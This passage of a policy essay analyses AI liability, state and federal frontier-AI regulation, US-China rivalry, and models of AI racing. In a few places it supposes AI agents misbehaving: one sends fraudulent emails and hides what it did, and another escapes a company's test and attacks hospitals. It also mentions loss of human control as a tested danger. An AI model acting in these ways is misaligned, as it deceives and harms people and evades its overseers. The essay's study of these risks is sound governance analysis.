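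State laws can reach companies based elsewhere. New York's Act applies to models that companies develop, deploy or operate in the state, so a company cannot avoid it by moving its head office. Dougherty (2026) reports that Illinois lawmakers estimate the three states account for roughly 40 per cent of the American AI market, which a leading company would be reluctant to give up. But a foreign laboratory that sells nothing in those states can ignore all three laws.

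Supporters of the state laws defend them differently, arguing that lawmakers do not yet know enough to write stricter rules. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe SB 53 as a way of producing the missing evidence. Companies design and disclose their own safety practices, and public bodies check their claims. They find that much still depends on how California applies the law, including which companies it covers and how detailed it expects their frameworks to be. They also say the state needs stronger independent testing and fuller reports of serious incidents. John Bailey similarly argues in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that compulsory transparency is the right place to start because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

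These are mainly judgements about the design of the laws. Only California's had taken effect when the two reports appeared, and it had been in force for less than a year. CSIS also found that the most burdensome proposals had failed and that those that became law resembled what the industry was already doing, so the laws may have changed less than their length implies. They could still help restrain a race by making it harder for the least careful company to fall far below the others' standards.

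### Amodei's plan for blocking dangerous models

Anthropic supported all three state laws. Amodei says that in 2023 and 2024 it was unclear what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so a detailed law would probably have missed the most important risks. He thinks this changed in 2026, particularly with Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that could find serious software vulnerabilities by itself. The White House briefly considered mandatory review of such models before release, but President Trump's executive order in June created only a voluntary scheme, under which companies can give the government early access to their models.

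In his June essay, Amodei asks for regulation closer to that of the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies American aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. If a model did not meet high safety standards, the government could block or reverse its release.

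The accompanying *Advanced AI Framework* by Anthropic (2026) would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would have to publish a report on their overall risks at least every six months and let an independent evaluator examine their most capable models. Fines would rise with a company's worldwide revenue, which would remove one of the main weaknesses of the state laws.

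The framework is more tentative than the essay about the power to block a model, and offers legislators a set of options. In the one it describes most fully, an agency could fine a company, forbid it to release more models until it had corrected a violation or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. The company would not need the agency's permission for each release. This is closer to American car regulation, in which manufacturers certify their own vehicles and the government can order a recall, than to aircraft certification. It would do less than a permission requirement to stop a company from releasing a model early and dealing with the consequences later.

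### Whether AI can have an aviation regulator

The larger difficulty with the comparison is that aircraft have agreed tests. The maker of a large airliner must show that a full load of passengers can get out within 90 seconds with half the exits blocked, and an inspector with a stopwatch can tell whether the design has passed. Nobody has an equivalent test for whether a model will escape human control. Anthropic's inconclusive biology tests show the same problem.

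Anthropic admits that "a mature independent evaluation ecosystem does not yet exist". The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found the same gap in OpenAI's plan for federal regulation, which was published eight days before Anthropic's. OpenAI was much more specific about overriding state laws than about how to measure danger, where to set the limits or who would do the assessing.

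Without agreed tests, a company in a hurry could look for the least demanding evaluator, and its rivals would have a reason to do the same. Anthropic calls this "evaluator shopping" and suggests that government agencies rate the evaluators and assign the best ones to companies at random. Vague standards would also give officials room to favour one company over another. As one safeguard, the framework would let the agency step in only for listed reasons, such as an evaluator having too little access or finding a significant danger of catastrophe, and not on its own view of the risk. But an agency that distrusted a model could then do nothing if a qualified evaluator was satisfied.

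Regulation can still be useful despite these problems. The first aviation regulators also lacked today's tests and built them up over decades. A legal duty to test AI models would give people a reason to develop better methods. But aviation authorities learned a great deal from crashes, and regulation of frontier AI is meant to avoid having to learn from a catastrophe. Amodei himself writes that the most powerful systems may soon resemble nuclear materials more than aeroplanes, and would then need stricter controls.

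### A speed limit on AI that improves AI

In November 2026 Amodei proposed a rule that would directly limit the speed of AI development. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the sequel to his September call for a joint slowdown, proposes five principles for future legislation: risk assessment, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the company, a slower pace for frontier AI as a whole, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build successively better AI systems.

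The speed limit would require a company that has trained a more capable model to wait before using it to help develop the next one. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, relays a Reuters report that Amodei wants the law to set this wait at 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, and has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

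Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait absurdly short. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of models would separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a decisive level of ability. Anthropic's waits would then add at most 12 weeks in total, while the proposed legal waits would add 12 to 18 months. The gap reflects the race, since a company that waits alone loses ground to its rivals, whereas a law would delay them all equally.

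The waiting period would also close the gap left by rules that apply only at release. It would be difficult to enforce, because a company could break it without anyone outside noticing, so evaluators inside the company would be important for detecting violations. Amodei wants them to have access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic has begun working with some.

Amodei does not want any of these rules to replace lawsuits. In passages quoted and endorsed in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he writes that companies should still pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, and that obeying the new legislation should not protect them from liability. He also rejects the idea that liability could ensure safety by itself. His position is close to that of van der Merwe and colleagues, and it favors negligence as the liability standard in the dispute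 between Ramakrishnan and Weil.

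## The case against stronger liability and regulation

Most opponents of stronger AI laws object to liability rules written specially for AI, to rules that differ from state to state, or to anything that would slow American companies but not their foreign rivals. Few want companies to escape all responsibility for harm.

### Whether courts know enough to judge AI companies

Kevin Frazier, a fellow in AI and law at the University of Texas, argues in *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) that the courts are being asked to act too soon. He was responding to a federal judge's decision to let a mother sue Character.AI and Google over her son's suicide. He called such lawsuits "unquestionably warranted", but he worries that nobody has settled what a reasonably careful AI company does. A judge with little technical knowledge would have to decide, and the ruling could steer the whole industry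 in a direction nobody intended. Frazier also doubts that state officials have the expertise to supervise AI companies or that there are enough qualified auditors. He warns of "accountability theatre", in which companies produce paperwork instead of safety.

Frazier himself accepts that tort law has adapted remarkably well to new technology, which partly answers his objection. A court can find negligence without an established custom by weighing how foreseeable and serious the harm was and how much a precaution would have cost. His objection has also weakened since June 2025, because three states have written parts of the safety playbook into law. It still has force in difficult cases, where people agree that a company should test its model but disagree about what the results mean.

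Weil (2025) answered Frazier within days in *The Case for AI Liability*, arguing that disagreement about AI's dangers is a reason to prefer liability. Legislators have to agree on how serious a risk is before they can write a sensible rule, but a court can wait for an actual injury.

The two also disagree about a Rhode Island bill that Weil helped to design. Suppose a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent sends fraudulent emails, steals people's identities and hides what it has done. Under current law, the victims might not be able to identify any precaution the developer failed to take. The bill would make the developer liable if the same conduct by a human would be a tort, and if neither the user nor anyone who had modified the model intended the conduct or could have foreseen it. Frazier objects that a developer could be liable despite taking considerable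 care. That is true of any strict liability rule, but this one partly addresses his concern about expertise, because the judge would have to decide whether a person who sent those emails had committed a tort, which requires no knowledge of how to train a model.

### Contracts in place of lawsuits

Dean Ball, who writes the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, thinks AI companies cannot count on escaping liability. American software makers have mostly escaped it because their terms of service disclaim responsibility and because lawyers have struggled to define what a careful programmer would do. Ball expects courts to start making exceptions for AI even if legislatures do nothing, and he thinks defending the status quo is the riskiest course for the industry.

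Ball suggests that a business using AI agents could agree with the developer in advance on who would pay for which harms. AI systems acting for each side would negotiate the terms, within limits set by law. A florist might get generous cover, while a hospital would get less because its risks are greater. In return, developers would be shielded from tort claims. Ball argues that this would guarantee business customers a payment when a model malfunctions, whereas under the present system a few lucky plaintiffs win large sums.

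A reader replying to Ball's essay points out that a bystander has signed no contract. If an AI model injures someone who has never used it, the loss has to fall either on that person or on the developer, and only the developer could have spent more on safety. Ball suggests that the contracts could include compensation for bystanders, but the developer and its customer would both save money by keeping it low, and the bystander would have no part in the negotiation. Legislators could set a minimum, but they would then be deciding how much a developer owes to strangers, as tort law already does.

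Ball also concedes that his scheme probably would not cover catastrophes. For those, he considers collective insurance, like the federally supported system for American nuclear power, or technical standards aimed at the worst risks. His proposal is therefore most useful for ordinary business losses and does little about the harm to outsiders that is the main reason for proposing stronger liability.

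### What delay costs

Delay can also lead to deaths. Suppose, with invented figures, that a new model would help doctors save 20,000 people a year. Delaying its release by six months would then mean 10,000 deaths that it could have prevented. If the danger is a disaster that would kill a million people, the delay saves lives on balance only if it lowers the chance of that disaster by more than one percentage point. Someone who puts the whole risk at one in a thousand would expect the delay to cause far more deaths than it prevented, even if it made the model perfectly safe.

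Ball observes that COVID vaccines, SpaceX launches, mobile phone masts and the internet all developed with some protection from lawsuits. Lyons (2025), in *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes*, argues that special penalties for AI would discourage its use in medicine, lending and hiring, where it could correct human bias. a16z, an investor in AI companies, similarly argues that AI could lower the cost of living by making health care and education cheaper.

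Weil replies that if AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, companies will still have strong reasons to build it after paying for the harm it causes. This is less persuasive for benefits that reach people other than the paying customers, as Ramakrishnan's medicine example showed, than for benefits that customers pay for. Lyons would apply existing law to AI, including negligence, so his argument counts against Weil's strict liability but hardly against Ramakrishnan's position.

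The harm from delay also varies greatly between proposals. A six-month wait could lead to many deaths if the model is useful enough, but California's requirement to publish a safety framework need not delay a release. How much liability has slowed innovation in other industries is an empirical question.

### State rules and the attempts to override them

Companies sell the same AI model across the whole United States, so each new state law adds to their compliance work. Frazier counted more than 1,000 AI bills in mid-2025, most of them in state legislatures. Large laboratories have compliance departments, which a start-up may not be able to afford. This objection is weak against the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois, because their main duties apply only to large developers. It is more convincing against laws like the Colorado AI Act, Lyons's main target, which put duties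 on organisations that merely use AI to make important decisions.

Weil adds that negligence principles are similar in every state and that strict liability gives companies no rules to comply with. Insurance costs could still vary by state, because states differ in how much they let courts award.

Frazier wants Congress to set national AI policy. In testimony to a House committee in September 2025, he argued for this on constitutional grounds, drawing on Hamilton's and Madison's criticisms of the early American confederation. The House had already passed a ten-year ban on many state AI rules that May, but it did not become law. The think tank R Street explains in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* that the ban would have covered liability rules unless they treated AI the same as other technology. It would therefore have blocked strict liability written specially for frontier AI but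 left ordinary negligence law in place.

In November 2025, lawmakers opposed another attempt to block state AI regulation, this time through the annual defence bill (letter from Rep. Matsui's office, 2025). President Trump then warned the states against regulating AI. Six months later, they were increasingly doing so anyway, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

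The 2026 proposals would replace some state rules with federal ones. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The law firm DLA Piper, in *US Federal*, finds that the draft would leave laws of general application in place but might override the state laws on frontier developers. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) called the draft the best federal attempt so far, but opposed passing it without a narrower override and stronger federal powers.

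In July, Obernolte and Trahan followed it with the FRONTIER Act. According to an announcement on Capitol Releases, this version narrows the override and requires the largest developers to undergo independent audits and report serious incidents to a new official in the Commerce Department. In September, Senate negotiators were considering a stronger bill but had not published its text. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that the bill would require companies to design their products to prevent catastrophes, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws.

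None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the differences between states to outlast November's midterm elections, but thinks the Democrats' victory in both chambers could lead to a federal standard.

Supporters of regulation have no reason to oppose every federal override of state laws. A federal law could apply the same rule to all American competitors, which would restrain the race more than three state laws. The danger is that Congress removes the state rules and puts little or nothing in their place.

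### Whether developers would move abroad

AI is well suited to regulatory arbitrage because a company can train a model in one country and sell access to it over the internet in another. Weil accepts that if one country imposed much stronger liability, some development might move to countries that did not.

Moving abroad would not cancel a company's liability to people it injured in the United States, but it could make damages hard to collect. An American court can seize only property within its jurisdiction. If a developer's data centres, bank accounts and staff were all overseas, a victim who won $1 billion in an American court would have to ask a foreign court to enforce the award, and that court might refuse.

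The parties may also dispute where to sue. In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) describes an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely linked him to a bribery scandal. The claim never went ahead, but it raised questions about which country's courts should hear such a case and whose law they should apply. Tran also imagines a Southeast Asian company that builds a medical chatbot on a freely available American model. A patient who received dangerous advice could probably sue the local company, but it is unclear whether the American developer would owe anything.

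Access to a large market, however, gives companies a reason to stay. A company with many American customers usually has contracts, payments and offices in the country, which a court can reach. It would gain by leaving the market only if the law cost it more than the market was worth. The company in Weil's example, which expects to pay $1.05 billion a year in damages, should stay if its annual profit from American customers before damages is $5 billion, but would do better to leave if that profit is $500 million.

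Companies do not always carry out threats to leave. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites a May 2023 report that OpenAI might leave the European Union if the EU's AI rules proved too strict. OpenAI still does business there, more than a year after the first obligations for general-purpose models took effect.

The risk of arbitrage also depends on what a rule covers. If the rule applies wherever a company sells its model, moving training abroad achieves little. A limit on using new models for research, such as Amodei's proposed waiting period, would be easier to avoid. A company might do the research overseas and sell the finished model at home, unless the law made compliance a condition of sale. A foreign developer that has no American business and gives its model away would be even harder to reach. If a criminal used that model to injure an American, the victim might be unable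 to enforce a judgment against the developer.

Weil proposes treaties under which countries would enforce each other's liability judgments. A victim who won a case in the United States could then collect damages through a court in the developer's home country without proving the whole case again. The Hague Judgments Convention of 2019 already provides for this in many civil cases but lets courts refuse to enforce punitive damages, which Weil's plan for near misses depends on.

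Tran also uses the treaties on nuclear accidents as a model. They make a plant's operator strictly liable and direct claims to it, so victims do not have to work out which supplier was at fault. But Tran thinks rivalry over AI makes a similar agreement difficult. A country that attracts developers with weak liability laws would lose that advantage by signing, so the countries whose cooperation matters most might have the least reason to join.

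### Whether domestic rules help China

The argument that regulation could help China overtake the United States applies even if no company moves. At a Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". The next month, OpenAI warned the US government of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". On this view, AI will greatly affect economic and military power, and American rules slow only American companies. American caution might even make the world more dangerous if it let a less careful Chinese developer take the lead.

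Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice". He accepts for the sake of argument that countries are racing, but thinks deregulation could make them safer only if extra speed produced a lasting lead, regulation seriously slowed companies down, and getting ahead without safeguards improved national security.

Abiri disputes the idea of a lasting lead, pointing out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9 to 2 per cent over thirteen months in 2024 and early 2025. This does not prove that every lead will be brief, and even a short lead could be valuable if the leader used its models to speed up its own research.

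He also argues that clear rules can help companies by reducing uncertainty, and credits environmental standards with helping to create the electric carmakers Tesla and BYD. The comparison is not very convincing, because AI may have no equivalent of a rule that rewards cleaner cars. The China argument is much stronger against Amodei's speed limit, which is meant to slow development, than against California's law.

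Abiri's argument about national security is stronger. A model released without safeguards could help criminals attack American computer systems or make biological weapons, and being ahead of China would not protect the country from either. A rule requiring companies to guard their models' weights properly would also protect the American lead, because foreign governments would find the weights harder to steal.

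China also imposes rules on its own companies. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, explains that China's Supreme People's Court applies fault-based liability to generative AI software, and that developers owe more care as their systems become more autonomous. China has no single national AI law yet, but on 3 November 2026 an official of the state planning agency said the country would speed up work on a basic, comprehensive one, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). The Chinese news site ifeng adds that companies would have to disclose risks and incidents, but would get transition periods and regulatory "sandboxes" where they could experiment more freely.

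China may still refuse to slow down. Enikos' *Κίνα* (2026), a Greek news report from September, reports that Beijing rejects American executives' calls for a slowdown as an attempt to lock in the US lead. The planned law weakens the claim that only American companies face regulation, but it does not address the fear that China would keep going if the United States limited the pace of AI development. That fear depends partly on security competition between the two governments.

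### Evidence that would settle the dispute

Companies have an interest in exaggerating how badly a rule would hurt them, so their actions are better evidence than their predictions. The opponents' case would be much stronger if developers moved their training abroad soon after a strict rule took effect, and cheaper electricity or easier access to chips did not explain the move. Researchers could also compare the same model's release dates in Europe and the United States. If European customers regularly waited months longer, and company records showed that the safety rules were the reason, this would be good evidence that regulation was delaying useful products.

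Withholding a model that failed a safety test would be a success for regulation, but withholding a safe model only because of paperwork would support the opponents' case. To test the argument about China, researchers would need to check whether Chinese developers caught up faster after an American rule took effect than before.

If no company leaves New York or Illinois after their laws take effect, that will be evidence against the most alarming predictions about those laws. It will be much weaker evidence about the effects of strict liability or a compulsory waiting period, which could cost a developer far more.

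## The case that states drive the race and need other restraints

The fear that China would carry on while American companies slowed down concerns a government. Some writers go further and argue that even well-designed liability rules and safety regulation do not cover the most important competitors.

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, describe a corporate race and a military one. They want safety regulation to stop companies from cutting corners, and international agreements so that each country can keep high standards with less fear that others will undercut it. They also recommend legal liability for developers, perhaps strict liability, but they list it as a remedy for the misuse of AI, not for the race.

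### Why damages do not deter a state

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) give the fullest version of the security argument in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, which had contracts with the US military. They start from the fact that no authority stands above states. A company can take a cheating rival to court, but a country under attack may find nobody willing to help, so it watches its strength relative to other countries.

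A new AI system that doubled the military power of both the United States and China would make neither country safer. If only one of them had it, the other would be in serious danger, and extra trade or tax revenue would not make up for that.

Weil's scheme makes a company careful by making accidents expensive. A government does not build weapons for profit, so damages cannot deter it by cutting into profit. If a court fined an army $1 billion, the money would move from one government account to another, and the legislature could raise the army's budget the following year. The officials who took the risk would pay nothing. Such fines would also be rare, because a state can generally refuse to be sued.

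States may also accept risks that they would consider absurd in peacetime. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine military leaders who believe that deploying more autonomous weapons carries a 10 per cent chance of losing control of superhuman AI, while holding back carries a 99 per cent chance of losing a war. If deployment removed the danger of defeat, they would deploy the weapons unless they thought losing control was about ten times as bad as losing the war. If two rivals independently took the same gamble, the chance that at least one lost control would be 19 per cent. The Cold War offers some support for the idea that states accept such risks. President Kennedy reportedly put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even, and neither side had wanted to face that danger.

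An episode from the Manhattan Project suggests that rivalry does not always destroy caution. *Superintelligence Strategy* recounts that when scientists feared an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept a risk of no more than three in a million. Compton's memoirs place his conversation with Robert Oppenheimer about this in 1942, when the Americans still believed they were racing Germany to build the bomb, although the paper dates the fear to after Germany's defeat, when the pressure was lower.

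The argument also depends on how decisive a lead in AI would be. If holding back raised the chance of defeat by only five percentage points, racing at a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe would be worthwhile only if defeat was at least twice as bad as the catastrophe. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the race is not clearly winner-takes-all. Even a country whose AI did exactly what it was told would face other catastrophic dangers, such as misuse or a gradual transfer of power to machines, which would limit what it could safely do with its victory.

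That is good advice, but governments may not follow it. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) observes that uncertainty about how AI weapons will perform in battle has already led several states to invest heavily, and that each state's spending can give its rivals a reason to spend. Company leaders also make the security argument. Amodei, who wants the whole frontier to slow down, rejects a complete pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

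### What happens when a government joins the race

A government can take over a laboratory, hire it or lean on it, and company law survives to a different extent in each case.

Nationalisation would make the government the owner of an AI laboratory. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has suggested a "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence. As Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe it, the government would use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private production for national defence, to send AI chips to a compound in the American desert. Directing the supply of chips is easier than seizing a company. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from running the steel mills he had seized during the Korean War, because Congress had not authorised the seizure. A forced takeover of an AI laboratory would probably need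 legislation too, and the owners could claim compensation.

After a government takeover, most of the incentives described in the earlier sections would disappear. A victim would have to sue the government. No shareholders would risk losing their investment, and Weil's insurance requirement would do little if the treasury covered the laboratory's liabilities. A state such as California would also struggle to impose its safety rules on a federal project. Claims from before the takeover might survive, depending on the terms of the purchase.

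A laboratory that contracts with an army remains a private company and is still liable for the chatbot it sells to the public. For the military work, American law protects some contractors from liability if they follow government specifications. The government could also agree to pay any damages itself, which would remove much of the company's financial reason to be careful. But a contract can also set a safety rule without a new law, for example if the army refuses to pay for a model until outsiders have tested it.

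Governments can direct companies informally, without a purchase or a contract. Officials summon executives, praise speed and make clear what the government wants. Long (2025), in *Tech industry met with White House to coordinate on Trump's science directives*, reports that 24 technology companies sent representatives to a meeting on the "Genesis Mission", an order for the Department of Energy and science agencies to adopt AI. The White House accord of September 2026 is another example. Informal direction changes a developer's legal position least, since the developer generally cannot defeat a negligence claim by showing that officials encouraged it to hurry. But a government that wants speed may be slow to enforce its own safety rules, and victims will find it hard to challenge unwritten pressure.

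### Agreements that inspectors can check

Supporters of the security argument look first to agreements between governments. Two rivals could agree, for example, not to train models above a certain size. Each would want proof that the other was complying. AI chips are easier to track than ideas, because training a leading model takes a large number of chips, usually in data centres that satellites can see.

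Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose several checks, chiefly to keep chips away from terrorists, which could also support a treaty. Sellers would need a licence recording each advanced chip, its buyer and any later transfer. Inspectors would compare those records with the chips in the building, and tamper-evident cameras would watch between visits. The chips themselves could also help:

- A chip could prove roughly where it was by answering timed signals. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of the sender.
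- It could stop working unless an authority regularly renewed its permission.
- It could refuse to connect to chips outside an approved list, which would make it harder to assemble a secret cluster large enough for training.

A chip's location does not show what it is doing, however, because the same hardware can run an existing model for customers or train a new one. An inspector who read the code would find out, but would also see commercial and military secrets. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that an AI system could read the code on site and report only whether the facility was complying with the agreement, though they call this speculative. Both governments would have to trust that nobody had tampered with the AI inspector, which may be as hard as trusting each other.

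Hardware checks also work only on chips that contain them. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese companies were ordering few of the Nvidia chips they could still buy because China was building its own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If this continues, hardware checks will cover a shrinking share of China's computing power unless China builds them into its own chips too.

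The main objection is that states may not want to stop. *Superintelligence Strategy* dismisses a voluntary moratorium because "militaries desire precisely these hazardous capabilities", such as hacking. Inspection can reassure a government that would like to stop if its rival did, but it cannot make a government want to stop.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang therefore rely on threats of sabotage. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one country made a bid for overwhelming superiority, its rivals would fear that it would either succeed or lose control of the AI, so they would disable the project before it finished. A government that expected this would have little reason to start the project.

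Such a campaign could escalate. Spies would first read the developers' messages. Hackers or bribed employees might then secretly corrupt the training data so that the model performed poorly. If that failed, the rival could openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply over the internet, and eventually fire missiles at it. Defence would be difficult. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang estimate that building a large data centre underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and a rival could still sabotage it during construction.

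They don't expect the balance to maintain itself. They want governments to explain in advance how they would respond to each step, build data centres away from cities and allow inspections that distinguish a dangerous project from an ordinary consumer service. They also suggest an understanding not to fortify data centres, like the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences.

A dangerous AI project may look much like a normal one, whereas a nuclear attack is hard to mistake for anything else. The same building might serve customers in the morning and run automated research at night. A government that struck too early could start a war over a harmless project, but if it waited too long, its rival might already have copied the finished model to other sites.

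Secrecy also weakens sabotage as a deterrent. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends cyberattacks partly because training runs fail for many reasons, so sabotage would be hard to identify. But a country that thinks its model failed by accident will try again. Sabotage deters only if the victim knows about it or expects it, and then the victim may retaliate. Even a successful attack may only delay a project. The paper's precedent is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, which delayed Iran's nuclear programme without ending it.

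The proposal also conflicts with the security step of the safety playbook, because deterrence by sabotage works only if foreign spies can get in. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang accept this and would aim for security good enough to stop terrorists but not a rival superpower.

### Laws and budgets that bind a country's own agencies

A legislature can use its power over spending to control its own government without a lawsuit. In the United States, the Treasury can spend only money that Congress has appropriated, and Congress can attach conditions. Congress could forbid the Defense Department to spend anything on an AI system that selects targets until an inspector outside the programme had reported on the system's tests. Officials who ignored the condition would themselves be breaking the law, so they would face a more personal threat than a fine on their department.

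*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that under international law, the right to life already obliges states to act in advance against the dangers of AI and to create a legal framework that binds everyone, including private developers. Legislators can use this argument, but no international court could readily compel a great power to act on it.

Legislators may share the generals' fear of falling behind, and few of them see the details of secret programmes. Officials have also evaded spending bans. In the 1980s Congress cut off military aid to the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, and members of the Reagan administration kept funding them with the proceeds of secret arms sales to Iran. A budget condition also binds only the country that adopts it, so a government that acts alone risks falling behind its rivals, as a company does when it slows down alone.

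### AI that refuses unlawful orders

Governments have always needed people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. In 1962 the captain and political officer of a Soviet submarine agreed to fire a nuclear torpedo at American ships. Vasili Arkhipov, the flotilla commander, happened to be on board and talked the captain out of it. Hendrycks and colleagues tell the story to show how much has depended on luck. They also worry that commanders could escape responsibility for war crimes by blaming their automated systems.

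"Law-following AI" is meant to keep some of that human check as machines replace soldiers and officials. Developers would train AI agents to refuse clearly illegal instructions, whoever gave them. An agent running a surveillance system might decline to track a president's political opponents without a warrant, as a conscientious official would. *Superintelligence Strategy* makes the milder proposal that legal frameworks should set basic limits on how AI agents behave, in the spirit of existing law.

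The government giving the orders may also control the training. It could have the refusals removed or buy from a supplier that sets fewer limits, and the Pentagon has already quarrelled with Anthropic over limits on military use. A legislature could require that every system the government buys be trained to refuse unlawful orders, but somebody would still have to check the secret ones. Many orders are also hard to judge. Whether an air strike is lawful can depend on how many civilians are nearby and how valuable the target is, and a system that refused too readily could get its own side's soldiers killed.

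Even an AI system that always obeyed the law would do little to slow the race. Building a powerful model in a hurry is usually legal, so if asked to help, it would have no unlawful order to refuse. Such a system would instead be useful for limiting what the winner could do afterwards.

### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

President Xi's state visit to Washington in September produced two agreements on AI. According to the official statements in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the governments set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due in November. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

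The incident channel is often compared to the Cold War hotline, and it could serve a similar purpose. If an AI agent escaped from a Chinese company's test and began attacking American hospitals, a quick warning from Beijing might help the hospitals defend themselves and persuade Washington that the attack was not deliberate. But Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. Nearly two months later, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

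Bessent widened the dialogue's purpose on 10 November. He expected the United States and China to share good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping humans in command, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump had said in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne reports that Bessent first said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and later said that no major military operation would start without a human. The second version is much weaker, because a general could approve an attack in the morning and leave AI to choose every target for the rest of the day. Bessent also mentioned other safeguards but did not explain how either side would check them.

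The published terms require the two governments to talk to each other and keep a line of communication open. Neither has to slow down, test a model, report a particular kind of accident or admit an inspector. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. The agreements may make a misunderstanding less dangerous, which is valuable, but they do not change the race.

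### Why rules for companies still reach much of what states use

Governments built the first atomic bombs, but private companies build the leading AI models, an important difference that the Manhattan Project comparison obscures. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang themselves write that several corporate-funded "AI Manhattan Projects" are already under way. The American government has to ask companies for access to their models. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to share early versions so that a Commerce Department centre could test them before release, according to giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*.

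A rule that binds these companies therefore also affects what an army can buy. Under Amodei's proposed waiting period, for example, the Pentagon would also have to wait for the next model. A company required to find dangerous behaviour before selling to the public would know about it before selling to the military.

This reply seems strong while governments depend on commercial laboratories, but they can end that dependence. A government that thought a safety rule was making it lose the lead could exempt military work, order a version of a model without the usual safeguards, or take over the laboratory. Stricter rules would make these steps more tempting. Laws that bind companies can restrain a state's use of AI only as long as the state chooses to buy AI on the commercial market.

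Domestic law also restrains only one side unless the rival has similar rules. Abiri, writing in Caixin on 24 November, proposed that the American and Chinese governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Each country could then enforce a common standard on its own companies, through its own courts and regulators, without letting foreign inspectors into its military laboratories. Each would still have to trust the other to enforce the standard, and neither would learn anything about models the other government was building in secret.

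## Whether the threat of damages makes competing firms more careful

Victims can sue a company but seldom an army, so the threat of damages mainly affects companies. It is less clear whether the threat makes companies more careful when they are racing each other. Economic models suggest when it should, and studies of doctors, aircraft and manufacturers show how people have responded when the law raised or lowered the cost of accidents.

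### An early model of an AI race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of skill and chooses a level of safety, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works, and if the AI fails, the result is a disaster.

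Teams also have a level of "enmity". At 0, a team doesn't mind who succeeds. At 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If no team knows anyone's skill, even its own, each chooses the safety level

s = μ ÷ (e × n)

up to a maximum of 1. Here μ is the range of possible skill, e is enmity and n is the number of teams. Doubling the number of teams halves the level of safety, and so does doubling the enmity. A wide range of skill makes teams safer, because skimping on precautions then does less to help them win.

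The table shows the chance of disaster that follows from the model's formulas when enmity is 1 and μ is 2.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 60% |
| Its own skill | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% |

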